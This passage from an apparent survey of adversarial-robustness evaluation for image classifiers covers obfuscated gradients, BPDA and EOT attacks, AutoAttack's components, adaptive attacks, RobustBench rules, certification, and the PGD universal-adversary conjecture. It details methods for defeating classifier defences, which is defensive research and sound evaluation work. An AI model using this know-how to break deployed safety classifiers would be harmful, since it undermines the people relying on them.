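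The other change is to multiply both weights by 1,000. Every label stays the same, but the margin at the clean input rises from 1 to 1,000. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss now contains a factor of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, so PGD can't move if it starts at the clean input. A random start lands close enough to the boundary for a usable gradient only about 3.5% of the time. Defensive distillation failed for the same reason.

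Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They distinguish three forms and give an attack for each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical problems. Attackers can handle these with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended network normally in the forward pass but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. In the example, this recovers the original classifier's gradient, and PGD reaches (0.2, 0.6). If the attacker also uses the approximation in the forward pass, the attack works much worse or not at all, because it is then searching on a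 different network.

*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomise the network or randomly transform the image before classifying it. Each gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at each step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

*Exploding and vanishing gradients* often come from defences that run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, for instance to remove suspected perturbations. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searching over z.

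Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on all nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy within the perturbation limits set in their papers, and the seventh kept 55% on MNIST. The other two were the MIT method and a variant of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below what its paper claimed.

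### Warning signs

A tester can often spot masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. More steps should help, so the longer search is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when ε is unlimited. An attacker who may replace the whole image can always cause an error.
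- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds errors on images where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows.

One defence, which combined many two-class networks by majority vote, was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy. The reported figure was a sign that the attack used in the evaluation was weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at ε = 0.031 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

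A defence can also pass all five checks and still rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues said that the checks might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat passing them as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, where they discuss defences that inject random noise into the network.

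Comparing white-box and black-box attacks may reveal little when a classifier is overconfident. If it gives every answer with nearly 100% confidence, a black-box attacker who watches the probabilities has almost as little information as a white-box attacker who computes gradients. In text experiments by Raina and colleagues, the overconfident DDi model was more accurate than the undefended model even under a black-box word-substitution attack (39.2% against 31.4%). To remove the effect of overconfidence, they divided the logits by a constant chosen to make the probabilities fit a set of validation texts as well as possible. They attacked this rescaled model and then tested the resulting texts on the original. Under Textfooler, this left the DDi model with 18.4% accuracy, less than a percentage point above the undefended model.

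They recommend this check for every robustness evaluation, and it takes little computation. It was less effective on a model they had made extremely *under*confident, where they had to choose the constant by running attacks with different values and keeping the one that worked best.

### Where plain PGD goes wrong

Even when a defense doesn't deliberately mask gradients, PGD with cross-entropy loss can be a poor test of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to the fixed step size and the choice of loss.

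The best step size differs between networks, and a tester who picks a bad one will overestimate robustness, even with extra iterations. In tests with 1,000 iterations on PGD-trained and TRADES networks, the loss soon levelled off for nearly every fixed step size. With very small steps it kept rising, but it ended no higher than with larger ones. The number of iterations a paper reports is therefore weak evidence of how strong its attack was.

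The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i - z_y\big)$$

As the probability of the correct class approaches one, every pᵢ in the sum approaches zero, as happened when the weights were 1,000 times larger. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 network for which nearly every gradient entry was exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

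The loss from Carlini and Wagner, which compares the logit of the correct class with that of its strongest rival, has a gradient that doesn't vanish in this way. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 8 and 2, where the first class is correct, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

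The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the ordinary version of PGD that was most often the strongest reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy loss. Choosing the step size automatically lowered this to 54.0%, and also switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

### AutoAttack, part by part

AutoAttack is a test that Croce and Hein designed to give the same result no matter who runs it. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, one after another. Each attack runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

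**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** This attack replaces PGD's fixed step size with a rule:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball.
2. At each iteration, compute an ordinary projected step. Move three quarters of the way along it, add a quarter of the previous move, and project the result back into the ball.
3. Pause at set checkpoints. With 100 iterations these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
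4. At a checkpoint, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last one raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
5. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

A search that jumps back and forth across a peak, as in the earlier example on an interval, raises the loss only about half the time, so it would fail the 75% test and its step size would shrink. The attack uses large steps to explore the ball early on and small ones to refine the best point later.

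**Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss** runs the same search but aims at one wrong class at a time. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. The targeted loss puts the gap between the correct class's logit and the target's in the numerator, and changes the denominator slightly so that the ratio can't become constant. Targeting helped on nearly all the CIFAR and ImageNet models that Croce and Hein tested.

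**FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the highest loss in a fixed ball. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, then moves towards the nearest point on that surface while pulling the search back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. FAB also runs for nine target classes. It uses gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it.

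**Square Attack** uses no gradients. Its ℓ∞ version begins by adding vertical stripes to the image, with each colour channel shifted up or down by ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each channel of the whole square by +ε or −ε at random, and runs the network. If the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, the attack keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it. The squares initially cover about 80% of the image and shrink in stages. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image. Since Square Attack only compares outputs, it still works on a network whose output is a step function, as long as some of the jumps lie within ε of the image.

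An image that survives AutoAttack has withstood 19 gradient-based searches of 100 iterations each, as well as Square Attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations. They also tested six networks with random components, three of them at two values of ε. Accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

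These CIFAR-10 results, at ε = 8/255 or very close to it, show why one attack isn't enough. Each figure is the accuracy that remained:

| Defence | Published claim | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with early stopping | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
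| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For the PGD-trained network, the DLR attack alone gives almost the same result as all four attacks together. The Max-Mahalanobis network is trained with a loss other than cross-entropy. It has no robustness, but the cross-entropy attack alone would make it look like the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier to date. The k-winners-take-all network sets all but the k largest values in each layer to zero, so its output jumps as the pixels change. On this network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network makes on clean images, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found the most.

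Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every error. It missed some against the k-winners-take-all defence, where running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence under test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its inventors had claimed, even though almost all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. The inventors of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the remaining defence didn't reply.

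Tramèr and colleagues usually used simpler attacks than the ones in the original papers. For the Max-Mahalanobis network, they attacked its training loss instead of cross-entropy, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. Another defence scored each class by adding up four loss terms, and its inventors had attacked all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one term had much influence on the scores. They targeted that term and got past the defence's detector by imitating the class scores of clean images, which reduced accuracy to 1%.

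A third case involved a detector that compares the logits for an image with those for a noisy copy. It can spot ordinary adversarial examples because they react to noise either more or less than clean images do. So the attackers searched for a perturbation that made the image's logits match those of a clean image from another class. That reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero.

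The attack on k-winners-take-all smoothed out the jumps by estimating each gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image. One hundred PGD steps with these gradients cut an adversarially trained version's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. This network differs from the one on RobustBench, so the 7.40% there is not directly comparable. The result also means adding k-winners-take-all to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. The training attack probably couldn't find the adversarial inputs either, so the network never learned to resist them.

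Several of the thirteen evaluations used a loss that Tramèr and colleagues call inconsistent, meaning that an input that maximizes it may not be an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues criticized the use of cross-entropy in the inner maximization problem for the same reason.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That seems too strong for some of their own cases, since AutoAttack also reduced a Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy to zero without adjustment. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

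Researchers have since tried using language models to break defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the research code. The agent that did best on the research code broke 21% of it and 54% of the course versions. Giving the models a published attack on the defence made no significant difference. These results are from March 2025 and are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

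The same project found that defences are often hard to check because their code won't run. Carlini and colleagues could run the code from only 46 of 211 papers that had made it public. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing documentation. Carlini and colleagues note that this doesn't mean those papers are wrong.

### The rules of RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from *RobustBench* because no standard attack works well across them: classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. These correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. The rules may shut out a good defence, and Croce and colleagues admit that they could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred that to publishing unreliable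 figures.

An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. They temporarily accept results without weights but mark them as unverified. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

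For some defences that modify an already robust network, the two figures lead to opposite conclusions:

| Modification | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2024), on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on an earlier network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse is an operation inserted into a trained network without retraining it. Under AutoAttack, it seems to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy to the leading network and one point to the earlier one. But when the attacker uses BPDA to get past the operation, both networks are slightly less robust than they were without it. The neural ODE block seemed to add almost five points. To show that this gain wasn't real, it was enough to attack the original network with Auto-PGD and test the resulting images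 on the modified one.

### What a certificate adds

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that no allowed change causes an error. It is a lower bound, because the proof method may be too weak to certify some robust images.

*Exact verification* solves the inner problem completely. In a network with ReLU units, each unit is either on or off, and once we know which are on, the logits are a linear function of the pixels. Finding the worst input is then a standard linear problem. A verifier searches through the on-off patterns that are possible within the ball, discarding whole groups at a time. But if 50 units can each be on or off within the ball, there are up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and exact methods don't scale to the top-ranked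 networks.

*Interval bounds* are fast to compute but inexact. They start with the range of each pixel and compute a range for every unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the half-width of the new range is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For a single linear layer, this gives the term ε‖w‖₁ from the earlier linear example. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other logit, the image is certified. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. However, it ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate over many layers, so the bounds are usually too loose to prove much about a network unless they were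 part of its training.

A network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), trained with bounds of this kind, shows what a certificate can achieve. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, its certified accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies in a gap of less than one point. It was also the most robust of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein attacked. On CIFAR-10 the price is much higher. These are the figures at ε = 8/255 in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench:

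| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for certification (2020) | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Leading adversarially trained network (2024) | 93.68% | none listed | 73.71% |

The certified network's robustness is low and known almost exactly. The other network's robustness has only an upper bound, but the true value would have to be more than 41 points below that bound for the certified network to be more robust. No known attack lowers the bound by close to that much.

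*Randomized smoothing* certifies a different classifier from the one it starts with. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the base classifier gives this label with a probability p above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

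in Euclidean length can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. Since p has to be estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with some stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The method needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure, so it works for large ones.

Randomized smoothing suits ℓ2 limits much better than ℓ∞ limits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Certifying that radius with a noise level of σ = 0.5, half the full range of a pixel, would require the classifier to give the same label to more than 99.97% of the noisy copies.

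### A checklist for a robustness claim

Someone reading a new claim can work through these questions in order. The early ones take minutes and often settle the matter.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** Look for the dataset, the norm, ε and the clean accuracy. Robust accuracies are comparable only if the first three match.
2. **Does the defence round, randomise or optimise its input?** If so, a good AutoAttack score proves little, and an attack that deals with that component has to come before any conclusion.
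3. **Does accuracy reach zero as ε grows?** If the paper has no such curve, run the attack at a few large budgets.
4. **Do the attacks rank as they should?** Many steps should beat one, and white-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random sampling. A PGD step of 2ε that beats smaller steps is another bad sign, since at that size PGD is close to a random search.
5. **Does the result survive rescaled logits?** Repeat the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, or use a loss like DLR that doesn't depend on their scale.
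6. **What does AutoAttack give on the full test set?** Count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.
7. **Has anyone tried an adaptive attack, preferably someone other than the inventors?** It should cover the whole defence, including any detector, and use a loss whose maximum really is an error. If the defence modifies an existing network, also try adversarial examples made for the original.
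8. **Is the defence better than plain adversarial training under the same attacks?** Use the same architecture and data for both, and stop both runs early.
9. **Is there a certificate for the same ε?** If there is, the distance between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack is the most that any future attack could take away.

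## Whether projected gradient descent is a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues at MIT conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". However, Croce and Hein later designed AutoAttack because plain PGD can miss errors.

### What the conjecture says

Mądry and colleagues use stronger wording elsewhere in the paper. In the introduction, they call PGD "the strongest attack utilizing the local first order information about the network". They later write that a network trained to resist PGD will resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". The strongest wording is in the preprint's abstract, which describes a guarantee against "any adversary". That phrase is defensible as a description of the min-max formula, since weights with a small enough robust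 loss resist every attack in S. But PGD training only lowers the loss that PGD finds, so the ICLR abstract's "well-defined class of adversaries" is more accurate. In the ICLR version, they also stopped calling protection against first-order attackers a "broad" guarantee and called it only a natural one.

Even the careful version leaves some things open. It concerns how high a loss attacks can reach, but nearly all tests count errors, and two attacks that reach similar losses can find different numbers of errors. It also sets no limit on computation. Evaluating the loss at every point of a very fine grid would find almost any adversarial example, and so would running PGD from enough random starts and checking every point it visited. The conjecture is therefore only interesting for attacks that use similar amounts of computation. Finally, PGD is a family of attacks, and its results depend on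 the number of steps, the step size, the restarts and the loss.

People have relied on the idea of a universal attack for three different claims:

1. A network trained with PGD resists other gradient attacks within the same perturbation set.
2. Attacks that don't use gradients are weaker than PGD.
3. Any network that survives PGD is robust.

The conjecture implies the first of these for networks that withstand PGD. Mądry and colleagues suggest the second when they discuss black-box attackers. The third goes beyond what they wrote, but defenders assume it when they evaluate with PGD alone. Croce and Hein found that most papers on defences relied solely on PGD or weaker versions of it.

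### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues liken the first-order attacker to the polynomially bounded adversary of modern cryptography. Because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, most cryptographic schemes aim to stop only attackers whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length n. A scheme counts as secure if every such attacker's chance of success, beyond what guessing would give, shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every higher power of 1/n as n grows. The MIT group wanted a similar limit for attacks on classifiers. They thought too little was known about the computational complexity of machine-learning problems to base the limit on running time, so they restricted attackers to methods that use gradients, reasoning that almost everyone in machine learning optimises that way.

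Limiting an attacker's method gives much less protection than limiting their computing power. A polynomial-time limit covers every algorithm that runs within it, however clever. But a first-order attacker can leave the MIT group's class by trying random changes and keeping those that help, which needs no more computing power than PGD.

Cryptographers also usually support a scheme with a reduction. They show how to turn any successful attack into a fast algorithm for a problem, such as factoring large numbers, that people have failed for decades to solve quickly. Nothing in the MIT paper implies that an attack much better than PGD would yield such an algorithm.

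The success rates also differ greatly. A cryptographer can lengthen the key until an attacker has practically no chance. PGD reduces the MIT network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 50%, and a defender has no equivalent of key length to increase. Reducing ε would lower the attacker's success rate, but only by assuming a weaker attacker.

The comparison with factoring works better as a description of how people come to trust an unproved claim. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but people believe it is because long, public efforts to find a fast method have failed. The MIT group invited the same kind of test when they challenged others to attack their networks.

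### The attacks in the MIT paper

Before the challenges began, the group had tried a range of attacks themselves. These are the main results for the networks in the paper, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the attacked network | 95.6% | 56.1% |
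| PGD, one run (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | the attacked network | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest setting | the attacked network | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD aimed at a wrong class, 40 steps | the attacked network | 92.7% | – |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | the attacked network | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD | a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| PGD | a copy trained on clean images | – | 86.0% |

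The strongest setting was 100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST, and a single run of 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

No other attack beat the strongest PGD attack, as the conjecture predicts. But most of the alternatives were also PGD, with a different loss or with gradients from another network, so the table covers fewer distinct methods than it has rows. One of these variants was slightly stronger than ordinary PGD for the same amount of computation. On MNIST, 40 steps aimed at a wrong class reduced accuracy to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for 40 ordinary steps.

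The fall from 93.2% to 89.3% on MNIST seems to conflict with the group's finding that PGD runs from 100,000 random starts around an image all ended with similar losses. If starting points hardly matter, restarts should find few new errors. They can still find some, partly because similar losses can lie on both sides of the decision boundary. The group also examined the losses around only five MNIST images, while the stronger attack changed the result for just 3.9% of the test images. Five images picked at random would include none of the affected ones 82% of the time.

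### Four years of public attacks

For the MNIST challenge, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published their training code and the network's architecture but at first kept the weights secret. Entrants sent in altered copies of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel more than 0.3 from its original value, and the group ran the network on them. In October 2017 they released the weights, and in November they opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. These are some of the entries:

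| Attack | Submitted | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| First-order attack on the logit gap to the best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% |
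| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

In almost four years, with full access to the weights and a free choice of method, entrants found errors on only 162 more images (1.62 percentage points) than PGD with 50 restarts. Between January 2020 and August 2021, the gain was only 25 images. This may mean that the best attacks had come close to the network's true robust accuracy, though attacks that share a weakness would also converge. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

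Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a matching challenge for CIFAR-10. A single 20-step run of PGD left 47.04% accuracy. In August 2018, Tianhang Zheng submitted the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which left 44.71%. This attack searches over distributions of images instead of altering each image separately. Three days later, Zheng submitted ordinary 20-step PGD with ten restarts, which left 45.21%. Restarts alone therefore closed nearly four fifths of the gap between single-run PGD and the new attack.

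A year later, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reported first place on that leaderboard, with 44.03%, for MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn.

RobustBench lists 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for the MIT method, one image away from MultiTargeted's result. The comparison is fair only if both attacks were run on the same weights. Croce and Hein, who first ran the AutoAttack test, don't say which weights they used, but the earlier results they quote, 47.04% on CIFAR-10 and 89.62% on MNIST, match the challenge entries exactly. So the networks are very probably the same. The networks in the paper's own tables are different ones, with slightly different clean accuracies.

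If the weights do match, one can estimate how many vulnerable images PGD missed. Croce and Hein measured clean accuracies of 98.53% on MNIST and 87.14% on CIFAR-10. Call an image vulnerable if the network classifies the original correctly but an allowed change causes an error. Subtracting the lowest known robust accuracy from the clean accuracy gives a minimum for the share of vulnerable images, 10.53% on MNIST and 43.11% on CIFAR-10. PGD then missed at least these shares of them:

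| Dataset | PGD attack | Accuracy left | Lowest known accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 steps, one run | 92.52% | 88.00% | at least 43% |
| MNIST | 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 88.00% | at least 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 steps, one run | 47.04% | 44.03% | at least 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 steps, ten restarts | 45.21% | 44.03% | at least 3% |

The conjecture has held up well on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, where the network is much more robust, a single run of PGD missed almost half of the images that later attacks succeeded on.

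Still, the claim that PGD-trained networks resist other gradient attacks has survived attempts to refute it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the defences they examined from ICLR 2018, but could not push the accuracy of the MIT group's PGD-trained networks below the published figure. The group's PGD-trained challenge network lost only about three points of accuracy in two years of attacks. Its FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks had lost all their robustness when the attack changed.

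### Where later gradient attacks gained

Those three points are real, though, and most of them came from changes to PGD itself. Gowal and colleagues report that the usual settings, signed steps of fixed size on the cross-entropy loss, were suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year. They typically start with Adam instead, an optimiser that adjusts each pixel's step using its past gradients. They use an initial step size of 0.1 and divide it by 10 halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They also replace cross-entropy with the margin loss, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. After tuning, ordinary PGD lowered the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 88.21%, further than their own MultiTargeted attack did.

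Gowal and colleagues explain the case for MultiTargeted with a linear classifier. With two classes, FGSM finds the worst input of a linear classifier exactly. With three, even PGD can fail. Suppose that one pixel can change by δ between −1 and 1, and that the two wrong classes have these logit gaps to the correct class:

$$z_1 - z_0 = 0.9\,\delta - 1, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.2\,\delta - 1$$

The classifier makes an error when either gap is positive. At δ = 1 the gaps are −0.1 and −2.2, so the prediction is still correct. At δ = −1 they are −1.9 and 0.2, so the classifier predicts class 2.

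The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps. It is lowest at δ = 0 and rises in both directions, so a run that starts to the right of zero climbs to δ = 1 and fails to find the error. A random start fails half the time, and two random starts both fail 25% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one run for each gap. The gap for class 2 increases as δ decreases, so the run on that gap finds the error from any starting point.

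The two end points also have fairly similar cross-entropies, 0.70 at δ = 1 and 0.86 at δ = −1, although only one is an error. A researcher who compared only final losses could easily treat them as equivalent.

Gowal and colleagues repeated this test with a million random linear classifiers that had one input and three classes. With two restarts, PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. They point out that good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD does worse against better classifiers. They also prove that MultiTargeted finds the best attack on any linear classifier if the perturbation set is convex and there is at least one run per wrong class. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, and say that one can construct cases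 where ordinary PGD does better.

Changing the loss within a single run also strengthens the attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this on a CIFAR-10 network from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's work on fast training. Accuracy under PGD was 47.14% with cross-entropy, 46.62% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 47.62% with the DLR loss. When the attack used all three losses in turn, accuracy fell to 44.50%, close to the 43.93% under AutoAttack. Alternating between only the Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses gave no improvement over the Carlini-Wagner loss alone. Adding cross-entropy probably helps because its gradient depends on all the wrong classes and can lead the search away from a point where it gets stuck with the other two losses.

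These attacks maximise something other than cross-entropy, so they may not beat PGD in the sense of the conjecture. Croce and Hein's tests of fixed step sizes avoid this problem because both PGD and Auto-PGD maximised cross-entropy. On the MIT networks for both datasets, Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than PGD at any fixed step size. On MNIST, PGD without momentum ended with a much lower loss than the other versions.

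An attacker using only gradients can find better maxima than plain PGD does, though whether they are "significantly" better depends on the dataset. The conjecture is close to true for the MIT networks if PGD means the whole family of projected gradient searches, with a free choice of step size, loss and starting points, but it is false on MNIST if PGD means the fixed recipe that most papers copied.

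### Attacks that use no gradients

Mądry and colleagues expected their networks to do even better against attackers without access to gradients. They described such attackers as able to evaluate the network on chosen inputs, but they didn't test an attack that does this. Their only tests without access to the network's gradients used adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

Transfer attacks were weaker. The best ones in the paper left 95.4% accuracy on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure came from FGSM on a network with a different architecture, which reduced accuracy slightly more than PGD on a separate copy did. Other researchers improved on the MNIST result in the secret-weights phase of the MNIST challenge. PGD on one adversarially trained copy left the target with 97.79% accuracy, while PGD on three such copies together left 93.54%. The best entry, AdvGAN, left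 92.76%, roughly the same as a single white-box run of PGD.

An attacker who can query the target for its scores, as in Square Attack, is in a stronger position. Other attackers see only the model's final decision, and Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, describe a competition that encouraged attacks of this kind.

On the MNIST challenge network, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 89.62% for PGD with restarts. In Croce and Hein's tests, a single Square Attack run of 5,000 queries was enough to reach 88.56%. That run took less computation than the PGD entry, whose 50 runs of 100 steps needed 5,000 gradients, each requiring a backward pass as well as a forward one.

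The likely reason lies in the network's first layer. Its three active filters each compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

for a pixel value x, where α and β are constants. Below the threshold β/α the output is zero and so is its slope. Above it, the output rises with slope α.

Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. A black pixel, with value 0, can rise only to 0.3, so the protection is real because no allowed change to the pixel affects the filter's output. A dark grey pixel at the edge of a pen stroke, with value 0.3, can rise to 0.6, which does change the output. But the filter's slope at 0.3 is zero, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient that raising this pixel would help. If the threshold were below 0.3, black pixels could also cross it, and the gradient would again be zero.

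PGD's random start sets the grey pixel to a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.6, which is above the threshold one time in six. Otherwise the pixel gets no gradient through this filter, and a signed step doesn't move it unless another filter responds to it. If an error requires three such pixels to rise together, all three start above the threshold in only one run out of 216, so 50 restarts have about a 21% chance of including such a run.

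Square Attack doesn't use the gradient. It can raise a whole square of neighbouring pixels by 0.3 in one move, which takes all three past the threshold, and then it checks whether the scores have changed. The layer after the filters also makes gradient attacks harder, because it keeps only the largest of each group of four neighbouring values and the other three receive no gradient.

The filters therefore provide real robustness and also mask gradients. The network learned them during PGD training, and the MIT group did not design them to have these effects. PGD training favors both effects equally because either one lowers the loss that PGD can find.

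Other results fit this explanation. Restarts give more pixels a chance to begin above a threshold, and they found an extra 28% of the known vulnerable images on MNIST but only an extra 4% on CIFAR-10. PGD with a different choice of starting points reached 88.13% on MNIST, slightly better than Square Attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for first on the ninth. On CIFAR-10, it was the strongest on only one of 28 deterministic networks at ε of about 8/255. That was the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps as the pixels change. The MIT group inspected the filters of only their own networks, so it remains a guess that the other MNIST networks had learned similar ones.

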